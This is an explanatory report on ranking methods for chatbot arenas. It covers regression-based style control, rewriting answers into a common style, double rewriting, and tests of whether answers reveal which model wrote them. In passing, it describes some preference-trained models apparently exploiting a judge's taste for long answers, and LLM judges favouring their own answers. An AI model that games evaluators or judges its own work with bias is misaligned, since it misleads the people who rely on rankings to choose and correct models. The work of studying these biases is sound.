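Length is harder to test because cutting an answer usually removes content. One solution is to prepare three versions: a short answer, a padded one with the same facts, and a complete one as long as the padded one but with more useful information. If A's advantage in the worked example came from padding, the padded version would beat the short one 56% of the time and tie with the complete one. If it came from completeness, the padded version would tie with the short one and lose to the complete one. Someone would have to check that the padding added no facts.

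An arena could also use the trial's result to improve its ranking. Suppose the trial found that padding alone had an effect of 0.15 per standard deviation. The analyst could then fix the length coefficient at 0.15 in the regression instead of estimating it from ordinary votes. Model A's lead would fall from 43 points to 17, which would remove the advantage it gained from padding while still crediting it for more complete answers. This assumes that voters respond to padding in ordinary battles as they did in the trial.

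### Formatting as part of what users want

Some people would object even to a correction based on a perfect trial. If readers prefer a formatted answer to the same words in plain text, it may be because the formatting makes the answer easier to use. Someone following a recipe is better off with numbered steps than with a paragraph containing the same information.

Research in education offers some evidence that formatting helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues, which covered 103 studies and 12,201 participants. It found that headings, emphasis and similar signals in teaching materials helped people remember what they had learned and apply it elsewhere, and that people reported less mental effort. Learning from a lesson is different from choosing between two chatbots, so this doesn't show that the votes won by markdown reflect better answers.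 An arena could test this by showing each reader an answer either with or without markdown, then asking a question about its content. If readers answered faster or more accurately with markdown, formatting would be part of the answer's quality.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, extends this view by treating language models as products that compete for customers. In this preliminary study of Chatbot Arena votes, the models that people saw as better also tended to do well on benchmarks. People's tastes differed mainly over style, including readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. If some users want detail and others want brevity, a single correction for length can't suit them all.

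Which ranking is more useful therefore depends partly on the reader's purpose. A person choosing a chatbot for everyday use will get answers with their usual length and layout, so the raw ranking is closer to that experience. A company building its own product can change the layout with a line in the system prompt, so it has more reason to look at the adjusted ranking, particularly for models such as o3, whose plain output in Scale AI's arena partly reflected a setting. Dubois and colleagues make a similar case for length control, arguing that people usually want to evaluate a model and not the prompt around it.

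Adjusting for length may also be justified even if long answers now win because they are more complete. Once developers know that length wins votes, they can add words without adding information, and length will stop being a sign of quality. Dubois and colleagues saw a possible case of this on AlpacaEval, where the largest falls after length control were among open models trained on preference judgements. They suggest that these models had exploited the judge's tendency to favour long answers. An arena's operators might reasonably accept some unfairness to thorough models to discourage padding.

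### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues call for publishing both rankings. This is a sensible response to the uncertainty about what the adjustment removes, because readers can then see which conclusions depend on the adjustment. Grok-2-mini's place, for example, clearly depended on whether length and markdown counted as quality, while OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest was first in every version of the ranking that LMSYS published in August 2024.

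The arena should also describe the adjustment accurately. It can fairly call the result a "ranking with length and markdown held equal," but the regression can't establish that it is a "ranking by substance." Zilinskas and colleagues similarly consider a control for length defensible, even if it removes some completeness, as long as the arena presents it as a choice and doesn't claim to have found the one correct ranking.

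A model's true quality may not lie between its two scores. It does in the worked example, where A's correct lead is between 0 and 43 points. But if voters also reward A for flattery, which neither ranking measures, both scores could be too high.

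## Rewriting answers into a common style before they are judged

Unlike the regression, rewriting answers into a common style doesn't require a variable for each stylistic habit, such as flattery. If a language model restates both answers in the same neutral prose, the compliments, exclamation marks and headers should disappear, even if nobody thought to measure them. But voters then judge only the rewritten answers, so the rewriter's mistakes affect the ranking.

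Most of the evidence on this method comes from LLM judges. A few studies with human readers have used some form of rewriting, but they reveal little about how it changes people's votes.

### The procedure in order

The analyst first chooses a target format. For most chat answers, the description "plain paragraphs in a neutral tone, without a greeting or closing remark" is enough. A template works better when every text has the same parts. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared researchers' ideas with a language model's, and used a template with seven fields, from the title to a fallback plan.

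The next choice is the length range. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, uses a strict one. Before judging, every idea is rewritten as a document with a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words. These limits match the conference papers on which the format is modeled. A common range removes most of the advantage of length, but any text outside it must lose content or gain padding.

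Chat answers range in length from a phone number to an essay, so it is safer to set the allowed length of each rewrite relative to its original, such as 80% to 110% of the word count. The two answers will still differ in length, but the analyst can control for that in the regression.

The rewriter should not be one of the ranked models or the LLM judge, and preferably should not come from the same company as either. Few capable models will qualify on a leaderboard that covers every major developer. One solution is to pick one of several rewriters at random for each battle and use it for both answers. Analysts can then check from the votes whether a model does better when the rewriter comes from its own company.

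The rewriter gets the same instructions for both answers, but in separate requests, so that it can't copy a good point from one into the other. Leaving out the user's question makes the rewriter less likely to write its own answer. The instructions should list what may change and forbid everything else. Si and colleagues allowed only changes to wording and formatting, and named details the rewriter must not drop, such as clarifications in brackets.

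They made one exception in their prompt, instructing the rewriter to replace any version of Claude or LLaMA mentioned in an idea with the latest one. This may have stopped an outdated name from counting against a good idea, but a similar instruction in a chatbot arena would correct out-of-date facts in a model's answer before it was judged.

The site checks that the rewriter has not added, lost or corrected any claims, then shows the new texts in random left-right order and collects votes. The analyst can fit the usual Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The site should also store the original answers so that others can check the rewriting.

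### From stripping markdown to full restatement

Rewriting can be mild or drastic. The table lists four options from mildest to strongest.

| Option | What it removes | What stays | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripping markdown by program | Headers, bold type, list markers | Line breaks, emoji, tone, wording, length | Deleting symbols that belong to code or formulas |
| Displaying both answers as plain text | Also emoji and differences in spacing and line breaks | Tone, wording, length | Making long answers hard to read |
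| Light paraphrase | Also greetings and some typical phrases | Most sentences and most of the length | Small changes of meaning |
| Full restatement | Also most of the wording and sentence structure | Claims and their order, examples, hedging, errors | Repairs, omissions and additions |

A program that strips markdown takes almost no compute and can't correct an answer's factual errors, but it can still damage the answer. Python uses two asterisks for powers, so a program that deletes every double asterisk turns `2**10` into `210`. Stripping also leaves line breaks in place, so a former list still looks like a column of short lines.

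Plain-text display removes that clue by joining the lines into paragraphs. Switching off markdown rendering is a poor substitute, because voters would then see the asterisks and number signs, and the more heavily formatted answer would look messy.

A paraphrase can be as light as replacing two words in an answer with synonyms, as *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) did. A full restatement gives the rewriter far more chances to change the meaning, so the analyst should use the mildest option that removes the cue in question. Using a language model to remove only markdown adds risk for no benefit.

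### Two answers before and after

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. Answer A has a large header, "Great question!", and three bullet points: "At 2,000 metres, water boils at **93 °C**, not 100 °C", "Cooler water cooks pasta more slowly" and "Eggs take longer too". The answer ends with "Happy cooking!"

Answer B is one unformatted paragraph: "Probably the altitude. Air pressure is higher up there, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta needs longer. Start tasting it two minutes after the time on the packet."

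B contains a mistake, since air pressure is lower in the mountains. A faithful restatement in neutral prose keeps it:

- **A, rewritten:** "At 2,000 metres, water boils at 93 °C instead of 100 °C. Pasta cooks more slowly in cooler water. Eggs also take longer."
- **B, rewritten:** "The cause is probably the altitude. Because air pressure is higher there, water boils at a lower temperature, so the pasta needs longer. Taste it from two minutes after the time on the packet."

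| Feature | Answer A | Answer B | After rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | Header, bullets, bold type | None | Lost |
| Tone | Greeting and cheerful ending | Clipped opening | Lost |
| Order of points | Boiling point first | Altitude first | Survives |
| Choice of example or tip | Eggs | Tasting the pasta early | Survives |
| Hedging | None | "Probably" | Survives |
| Error | None | Air pressure "higher" | Survives |

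A less faithful rewriter could change "higher" to "lower", which would make the sentence read better but hide B's mistake from voters. Even the faithful version loses the bold type in A, which usefully drew attention to the key number.

A reader or a program could still recognise a model from the features that remain after rewriting, for example if the model always adds a related case such as the eggs. Removing those features would change what the answer tells the user.

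### How rewriting can distort the comparison

Changing "higher" to "lower" would help B and do nothing for A. This problem is general, because a weak answer has more to fix. Suppose the rewriter fixes a serious mistake in 5% of a weak model's answers, and each fix raises the chance of winning from 20% to 50%. The model's win rate would rise by 1.5 percentage points, which is equivalent to about 10 rating points in an even match-up.

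*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) contains a possible example from scientific papers. Its rewrites made a paper's rhetoric about novelty, evidence or scope more positive or more negative. Among papers that AI reviewers had first rated 3 or lower, average ratings rose after both kinds of rewrite. GPT-5.5's average went from 3.00 to between 3.42 and 3.83, and Sonnet 5's from 3.00 to between 3.25 and 3.67. The rewriter may have made weak papers clearer whatever its instructions. But papers selected for a low score also tend to score higher on a second reading by chance, so part of the rise could have occurred without any rewriting.

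Long answers can instead lose useful content. A rewriter that cuts 900 words to 300 must choose which points to keep, so voters judge those choices along with the model's work. The rewriter may drop the warning that made the long answer better. Caveats are especially easy to lose because they can look like filler.

A strict format can also force the rewriter to invent content. *ResearchStudio-Idea* requires every method to include equations with explanations. If an idea has no equations, the rewriter has to supply them, and the judge may think the idea was more precise than it was. The same procedure deletes notes that mark unresolved design choices, because only one of the four compared sources includes such notes. Keeping them would have put that source at a disadvantage for showing its gaps, but removing them hides information that a reader might want.

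Rewriting can also favour answers that already resemble the rewriter's usual prose, because they need fewer changes than answers in an unfamiliar style and so are less likely to be damaged. Using an LLM judge from the same family as the rewriter is a further problem, because judges can favour their own writing. In an experiment by Mahbub and Feng, each of the three stronger judges became more likely to choose a rival's correct answer when it came with an explanation that the judge had written.

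Finally, formatting is sometimes part of an answer's meaning. Indentation determines what Python code does, a table shows which number belongs to which row, and a misplaced bracket changes a formula. The safest approach is to replace each code block, table and formula with a placeholder, rewrite only the surrounding text, and then restore the originals. These blocks will keep their own style, including any code comments. If they make up most of the answer, rewriting achieves little and the regression is the better tool.

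### Checking that the meaning has survived

A useful check compares the rewritten answer with the original, not with the truth. Otherwise, a checker may approve a corrected mistake as an improvement. It should look for three kinds of change:

- **Added claims:** the new text contains a fact, example or step that the original lacks.
- **Lost claims:** a point, condition or caveat has disappeared.
- **Corrected claims:** the new text fixes an error or turns a vague statement into a precise one.

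A program can compare the numbers, names and links in the original and rewritten answers. A language model can then list the claims in each and match them. Changes of certainty need a separate check, because a summary can easily drop short words like "probably" and "may". People should check a random sample by hand, including some answers that passed the automatic tests.

In the study by Si and colleagues, the first author read all 49 human ideas after rewriting to make sure the content was intact. This isn't feasible for hundreds of thousands of battles, but checking a random sample can put an upper bound on the error rate. If a checker finds no changed claims in 300 randomly chosen rewrites, the analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%.

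A more precise way to test whether the rewriter corrects mistakes is to insert known errors into 100 answers, run the rewriter and count how many errors remain. Doing this separately for answers from strong and weak models shows whether the rewriter helps one group more.

Code allows a more objective check. Mahbub and Feng had a language model change the style of Python solutions while leaving the comments alone. They then ran the old and new versions on the same test cases and discarded the 2% of pairs whose results differed. Matching outputs don't prove that two programs always behave identically, but comparing outputs catches many mistakes that a reader would miss.

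When a rewrite fails, the site can try again and drop the battle if the second attempt also fails. The analyst should report which battles this removes. If most of them involve tables or long technical answers, the remaining votes will underrepresent models that are good at such tasks.

### Double rewriting

Even a careful rewriter makes changes that nobody requested, which is a particular problem for experiments that use rewriting to measure the effect of a style. If a rewriter asked to add markdown to an answer also fixes its typos, comparing the result with the original measures the combined effect of both changes.

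Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed rewriting the answer twice. Suppose the original has the feature of interest. The rewriter first removes the feature and then, starting from the new text, puts it back. The analyst ignores the original and compares the two rewritten versions:

effect = R(rewritten twice, with the feature) − R(rewritten once, without the feature)

R is the score from a reward model. If the original lacks the feature, the rewriter adds it and then removes it, and the analyst again subtracts the score without the feature from the score with it. Averaging these differences over many answers gives the estimated effect of the feature. The rewriter has corrected the typos in both versions, so the correction does not affect the difference between their scores.

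Reber and colleagues tested this with film reviews. They chose a feature that should not affect quality, whether the review began with a vowel, and added typos only to reviews that did. GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, fixed the typos without being asked. In one example, the original review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, then rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across all the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate grew less accurate as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

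The method's mathematical guarantee needs two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and they must change the score by the same amount with or without the feature. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because shortening an answer drops details that the rewriter can't restore when it lengthens the answer again, so it has to pad or invent. Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests. Their estimate may partly reflect padding, so it doesn't show that the details in a long answer are worthless.

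The experiments in *RATE* used reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues later used the same idea in their tests with human judges.

However, double rewriting can't remove the rewriter's influence from a ranking, because it compares two versions of one answer, while a battle compares answers from two models. If the rewriter adds *a* to the appeal of model A's answer and *b* to that of model B's, the vote includes the difference *a* − *b*. Using the same rewriting instructions for both answers makes this difference zero only if the rewriter improves both equally, which it probably won't when one answer is full of mistakes and the other has none.

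But a round trip can reveal the problem. The analyst takes a model's formatted answers, has the rewriter turn them into plain prose and back, and shows voters the original beside the final version. Both have roughly the same style, so any preference should come from the rewriter's side effects. Suppose voters prefer the round-trip version of B's answers 60% of the time, a gap of about 70 Elo points, but have no preference between the two versions of A's. The rewriter would then give B an advantage of up to that amount, since one pass should usually have a smaller effect than two.

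### Evidence from LLM judges

Many tests of rewriting concern self-preference, a judge's tendency to choose its own answer over a better one from another model. If the judge relies on recognising its own style, rewriting all the answers into a common style should weaken the bias.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different Chen from the one who studied tone and emoji) tested this in *Beyond the Surface* on 500 instructions from AlpacaEval. They paired models and had each model judge its own answers against its partner's, with the answers shown in both orders. A panel of other language models judged the same answers as a reference. The bias score is the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the panel gives it. On 100 instructions, the panel agreed with human annotators 74% of the time.

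For the rewriting test, DeepSeek-V3 restated both models' answers in an "attractive" or "humorous" style. The researchers removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel so it would not judge its own rewrites. The table shows the results they highlight.

| Judge | Partner | New style | Bias before | Bias after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 18.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 3.3% | 1.4% |
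| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0% | 1.2% |

All four scores fell, but none reached zero. The biggest drop was for a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had not been trained to follow instructions, which few people would choose as a judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell by 2.5 percentage points, or about a dozen of the 500 instructions, which could be due to chance.

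The fall for Llama also has more than one possible explanation. The two bias scores in a pair add up to the disagreement between the two models about how often each wins, because any win that the panel takes from one model goes to the other. This disagreement fell from 22.0 to 8.6 points. The models may have stopped recognising their own style, but DeepSeek-V3 may also have improved the smaller model's answers.

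Suppose the smaller model is such a poor judge that it picks winners at random, giving its own answers 50% of the wins, while the larger model gives those answers 28%. If rewriting repairs the smaller model's weak answers, the larger model might give them 41%. The disagreement would shrink from 22 to 9 percentage points even though neither judge treats its own writing any differently.

Chen and colleagues checked whether rewriting preserved meaning by comparing embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. For one model, the embeddings of the original and rewritten answers largely overlapped. Embeddings can show that two texts are about the same subject, but they may hardly change when a rewrite alters a figure or corrects a mistake, so this check can't rule out that rewriting corrected some of the answers.

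Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give another reason to be careful with such scores. A judge that fails a question may also be bad at recognising the right answer, in which case it will often choose its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards itself. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave its own worse answers an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' worse answers.

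Roytburg and colleagues found that this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured across four earlier experimental designs, including the one from *Beyond the Surface*. A smaller bias remained, particularly in some larger models. They used a different measure, so their percentage can't be applied directly to the 18.7% in the table. But their result makes it more likely that much of the original bias had little to do with style.

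Mahbub and Feng used authorship obfuscation, which means changing a text to hide who wrote it. Their judges compared answers to reading-comprehension questions with known solutions. When a judge's own answer was wrong, replacing two of its words with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer it. Mistral-Small-24B, for example, chose correctly in 33.5% of these cases, compared with 26.8% without the swaps, and Kimi K2 in 32.2%, compared with 28.8%.

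Two checks suggest that the swaps had not simply made the answers worse. Thirty annotators compared the original and edited versions of 500 answers, with five people judging each pair, and showed no preference for either. The edits also had less effect on judges that had written neither answer than on judges evaluating their own work. However, the swaps sometimes made a judge reject its own correct answer. Over all cases, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with DeepSeek-V3 losing 2.8 percentage points.

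A stronger change, in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer into the judge's own style, increased self-preference instead. Mahbub and Feng conclude that without differences in style, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. The paraphrase may also have damaged the rival's answer, and the judge's own answer was not paraphrased. A neutral rewriter that restates both answers avoids this imbalance, but a judge could still prefer its own conclusion, because the rewriting has to preserve it.

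### Evidence from human readers

Human voters don't write any of the answers they compare, so findings that LLM judges prefer their own answers apply to them only loosely. Voters may have a similar bias towards a chatbot whose style they recognise and like, but studies of LLM judges can't be used to measure how strong this bias is.

Si and colleagues ran the closest test with people. They used a language model to put all the research ideas into one style, and experts in a small trial could then tell the AI ideas from the human ones only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This result is uncertain because the trial was small. With 40 guesses, for example, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 65%.

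In the main study, 79 researchers reviewed the ideas and rated the AI ones as more novel. Since all the ideas had been standardised, formatting differences are a less likely explanation. But Si and colleagues didn't collect reviews of the original versions, so we can't tell whether rewriting changed the ratings.

Reviewers can sometimes tell that a text is AI-generated even when its source is hidden. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers judged AI research proposals and published papers without knowing which was which. They labelled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews and the papers in 39%. This study used different models, texts and reviewers from the earlier one, so the contrast with the earlier 50% can't be attributed to rewriting.

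SciArena, which makes the formatting of answers consistent before researchers vote, is closer to ordinary chatbot voting. But it had no second group of voters who saw the original formatting, so we can't tell how much the reformatting changed its ranking.

### Rewriting compared with regression

Rewriting and regression make different compromises.

| | Style control by regression | Common-style rewriting |
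| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes needed | Existing votes | New votes on rewritten answers |
| What voters see | The answers that users receive | The rewriter's versions |
| Features covered | Only those with a column | Any that the rewriter changes, measured or not |
| How it makes style equal | Predicts the result at equal style | Tries to make the two texts alike |
| Main source of error | Style that varies with quality, or that nobody measured | Changes to the content |
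| Cost of repeating it | Seconds or minutes of computing | Another round of rewriting and voting |

The computing cost of rewriting is small. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. At that price, rewriting both answers in 100,000 battles would cost about $240 if the answers were as long as the reviews. Votes and human checks cost much more. The site also can't start rewriting until both answers are finished, so voters can't read them while the models are still generating them.

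The more serious drawback is that the votes may not measure what the ranking claims to measure, because voters no longer judge the text that users receive. A model gets no credit for excellent step-by-step layouts, and one that buries its answer in a confusing paragraph may be judged on a clearer version. The ranking reflects which model's content people prefer after a particular rewriter has presented it. Like the adjusted ranking, it is more useful to companies that reformat answers than to everyday users.

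Regression leaves the answers unchanged, but its adjustment can be wrong when voters' reactions don't follow its formula, as may have happened with the DeepSeek-trained chatbot's one-line replies. Rewriting can avoid this problem for layout and tone, but it can't make a one-line reply as long as a full explanation without adding material, so the objection about padding and completeness remains.

An arena could also combine the two methods by stripping markdown with a program and controlling for length with the regression. The analyst must then count tokens in the rewritten answers, since those are the ones the voters saw.

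To measure how much difference rewriting makes, an arena could show the original answers in a random half of its battles and rewritten answers in the other half. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time with the original answers and 52% with the rewritten ones. A's lead would fall from about 70 points to 14. Detecting a difference of this size with 80% probability takes about 600 votes per group, not counting ties. The 56-point drop would combine the effect of style with the effect of any errors the rewriter fixed or introduced. Running the round-trip test on both models' answers could help separate the two.

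## Testing whether answers still reveal which model wrote them

With style control, voters still see every identity cue in the original answers, and some may guess which model wrote them. A regression run after the vote can't undo those guesses. Rewriting the answers before voters see them could prevent the guesses, but only if the new versions no longer reveal which model wrote the originals.

### Where an advantage from recognition ends up

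Suppose voters recognise model A in a share *r* of its battles, and recognising it adds *b* to its log-odds of winning because they like the company behind it. A's average advantage, *h*, is then roughly *r* × *b*. Model B has an average advantage of its own, which may be negative if voters dislike its maker. When A is on the left, its log-odds of beating B are

(β_A + h_A) − (β_B + h_B) + Z·γ

where β_A and β_B are the coefficients the two models would have if nobody recognised them, and Z·γ is the usual style term.

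The regression has one column for each model, and h_A is present on average in all of A's battles. The votes therefore determine only the sum β_A + h_A, which the regression estimates as A's coefficient. More votes would not separate the two terms, and neither would an extra column marking A as a recognisable model, because that column would be identical to the one A already has.

For example, if voters recognise A in 30% of its battles, and this raises its chance of winning those battles from 50% to 62%, A wins about 54% overall. This adds about 26 points to A's score in both the raw and the adjusted ranking.

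The style coefficients can absorb part of the advantage if recognition depends on a feature the regression measures. For example, if voters recognise model A only when it uses many headers, the header coefficient would include some of A's advantage. But the same coefficient applies to every model, so the correction would also take points from other models that use headers.

### A test with a classifier

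An analyst can test whether answers reveal which model wrote them by training a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. With five models, the analyst gives each the same prompts and keeps three versions of every answer: the original, a copy without markdown, and a full rewrite. If the prompts differed, the classifier could learn which topics each model had written about.

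The analyst then sets aside a fifth of the prompts and all their answers, and trains one classifier on each version of the remaining answers. Each classifier predicts which model wrote each held-out answer. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. With 1,000 test answers, guessing will usually give an accuracy between 17.5% and 22.5%, so accuracy clearly above that range means the text still contains clues about which model wrote it.

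The test needs a separate classifier trained on the rewritten answers. One trained on the originals might fail on the rewrites only because their style differs from its training data. Voters on a site that rewrites every answer would have time to learn the new style, so the classifier should be trained on it too.

A poor result can also come from a weak classifier or too little training data. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, found that a logistic regression on words and two-word phrases identified the right model 85.5% of the time. A fine-tuned language model reached 95.1% on answers without punctuation or markdown. Its accuracy improved with more training data, up to about 10,000 samples.

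If a strong classifier can't identify the models better than chance, voters probably can't recognise them either. Above-chance accuracy is weaker evidence that a rewriting method has failed, because a classifier can use cues that voters don't, such as how often an answer uses the word "the". It can also use differences in the advice the models give, which a faithful rewriter has to preserve. Accuracy of exactly 20%, the chance level, is therefore an unrealistic target for open-ended questions.

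### How much survives rewriting

Sun and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, using 10,000 training answers and 1,000 test answers from each. They had another language model, such as GPT-4o mini, paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarise them in one paragraph. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues ran a similar test in *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (October 2026), using eight models and 799 prompts. The table gives the share of answers that each study's classifier attributed to the right model.

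| Version of the answer | Sun and colleagues, five models | Modarres and colleagues, eight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 97.1% | 81.4% |
| Without markdown or punctuation | 95.1% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 71.9% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped | – | 55.9% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | – |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | – |
| Random guessing | 20% | 12.5% |

In the second study, Modarres and colleagues also removed capital letters, emoji, and words from the beginning and end of each answer. They had more models to choose from, a simpler classifier and only about 640 training answers per model, so their lower figures don't mean that models have become harder to tell apart since 2025.

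In both studies, paraphrasing left most of the identity cues in place, so a language model's paraphrase can't be assumed to be anonymous. Sun and colleagues asked only for a paraphrase with the same meaning. They set no common length, layout or tone, so the paraphrases may have kept much of the originals' structure. A full restatement under stricter rules should hide the author better, but nobody seems to have run this test on one.

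The summaries come closest to a common format because each had to fit into one paragraph, but the classifier still identified the right model almost three times as often as chance. Summarizing also discards much of the content, so summaries would hardly be a fair substitute for the answers in an arena.

Removing markdown alone does little to hide which model wrote an answer, because the words are an even stronger cue than the markdown. When Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with "xxx" and kept only the formatting marks, the classifier still identified the model for 73.1% of the answers. When they removed the markdown and punctuation and shuffled the remaining words, accuracy was 88.9%. GPT-4o, for instance, often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude tended to use phrases such as "based on the text".

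Asking the models themselves for a plainer style had a similarly small effect. For four smaller open models, an instruction to use plain text lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%, and a limit of one paragraph and 100 words lowered it to 93.0%. SciArena uses the plain-text instruction, so its answers may still be recognisable despite their uniform formatting.

Modarres and colleagues also measured which kinds of cue survive. A classifier that used only length, layout, punctuation and repetition scored 52.4% on the original answers and 23.1% on those that had been paraphrased and stripped. One that used only words and short strings of letters dropped from 80.1% to 53.9%. The heaviest treatment therefore removed most of the habits a reader would notice at a glance, and much of what remained was vocabulary. This supports rewriting, because voters are less likely to notice slight differences in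 word frequency.

The classifier's accuracy depended heavily on the type of prompt. With unaltered answers, it identified the right model for 95.3% of requests for arguments or advice but only 35.9% of requests to rewrite a text, where the user supplies the content and the models have less room to differ. An arena should therefore report the results by task, since an overall figure could hide this gap.

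### New versions and untrained detectors

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, tested whether a classifier can still recognize a model's family after the model is updated. They trained the method of Sun and colleagues on the oldest of four versions each of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama. The classifier had to name only the family, not the exact version. It was right 99.6% of the time on the versions it was trained on, 72.0% on later versions, and 65.3% on later versions writing about new subjects. All the texts were between about 90 and 220 words long, so large differences in length can't explain these results.

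A model family's style evidently carries over partly from one version to the next. An analyst should retrain the classifier whenever important new models join the leaderboard. Otherwise, the classifier's accuracy will fall, and the analyst may wrongly conclude that the rewriter has improved.

The latest language models can often identify a company's writing without any training for the task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (November 2026) gave five such models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, with no list of candidates or writing samples. The three best detectors named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. For texts from the other eight companies, the best of these detectors was right only 35% of the time.

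Exact versions were much harder to identify. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest detector, named the correct version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company. This difficulty does little to protect a blind vote, since voters are probably loyal to ChatGPT or Claude in general and not to a particular release.

Desai and colleagues also had the detectors explain their choices. Some of the cues the detectors cited would disappear in a rewrite, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes or Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Others are partly a matter of content. The detectors associated GPT with hedged claims and Claude with granting an opposing point before answering it, and a rewriter that removed those habits would change what the answer claims.

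The three best detectors wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese models, to Claude. Desai and colleagues connect this to reports that rival companies have trained models on Claude's output. If voters make the same mistake, Kimi K3 could gain votes from people who like Claude. The size of *h* depends on which model voters believe wrote an answer, whether or not they are right.

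### Whether people can tell models apart

There is far less evidence about human readers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU study shows large language models have distinctive styles*, when Sun and the other researchers tried to tell two models apart themselves, they were right 60% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

We can turn such a result into a rough recognition rate. If people recognise a share *r* of the answers and guess at random among *k* models for the rest, their accuracy *a* is r + (1 − r)/k. Rearranging gives

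r = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

For two models, an accuracy of 60% to 70% corresponds to a recognition rate of 20% to 40%. The example at the start of this section uses 30%, the middle of that range. But these researchers had studied the models closely and knew which two to choose between, while a visitor to Chatbot Arena may be reading any of dozens. Still, the visitor doesn't need to identify every model, since recognizing the one they use every day is enough to affect a vote.

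Most other studies test whether people can tell AI writing from human writing. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably tell the two apart. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 33 participants classified research paper abstracts as human-written, AI-generated or AI-edited, and did no better than chance. They correctly identified only 3 of the 33 AI-generated abstracts.

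Experienced readers can do much better. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired people who often used language models for writing to label 300 articles as human or AI. The researchers gave them no special training, yet the majority vote of five of them misclassified only one article.

Spotting AI text is a different skill from recognizing which model wrote it, so none of these three studies gives a recognition rate for a chatbot arena. They do suggest that the rate will vary widely between voters. A survey of casual visitors might find almost no recognition even if the site's regulars, who may cast many of the votes, are good at recognizing models. Arena lets users stay in the same chat when it draws new models, so a regular may begin a blind battle just after reading an answer labeled with its model's name.

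### Asking voters to guess, and checking their votes

An arena could measure recognition by asking voters, in a small random share of battles, to guess which company made each model. The question should come after the vote but before the site shows the names, so that it doesn't prompt voters to think about authorship while they are choosing. It should list the main companies and include "don't know". Each voter will probably answer several times, and some will guess better than others. *LLM or Human?* compared guesses with chance using a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for such differences between people.

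The arena's operators would also need to test whether the guesses are related to the votes. If voters have named their favourite company in advance, the analyst can add a column to the regression that is 1 when a voter believes only the left-hand answer comes from that company, −1 when the voter believes only the right-hand answer does, and 0 otherwise. The analyst can estimate this column's coefficient because different voters make different guesses about the same model. A coefficient of 0.3 would mean that believing an answer comes from one's favourite company is associated with an advantage of about 52 points for that answer.

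However, this coefficient could exaggerate the effect of recognition. Someone who has just chosen an answer may assume that their favourite company wrote it, in which case the vote influenced the guess. A person may also prefer Claude because they like concise answers, and would vote for concise answers even without knowing who wrote them.

An experiment with labels avoids both problems. The arena shows two groups of volunteers the same pairs of answers with company names above them. One group sees the correct names and the other sees them swapped, and the arena tells everyone about the swap afterwards. Because the answers are the same, any difference between the groups' votes comes from the names. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) used blind tests and altered labels in this way to study people's bias against AI writing. It also cites earlier work in which evaluators favoured human writing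 once they knew the sources. Bias for or against particular AI companies could be larger or smaller than the bias against AI writing.

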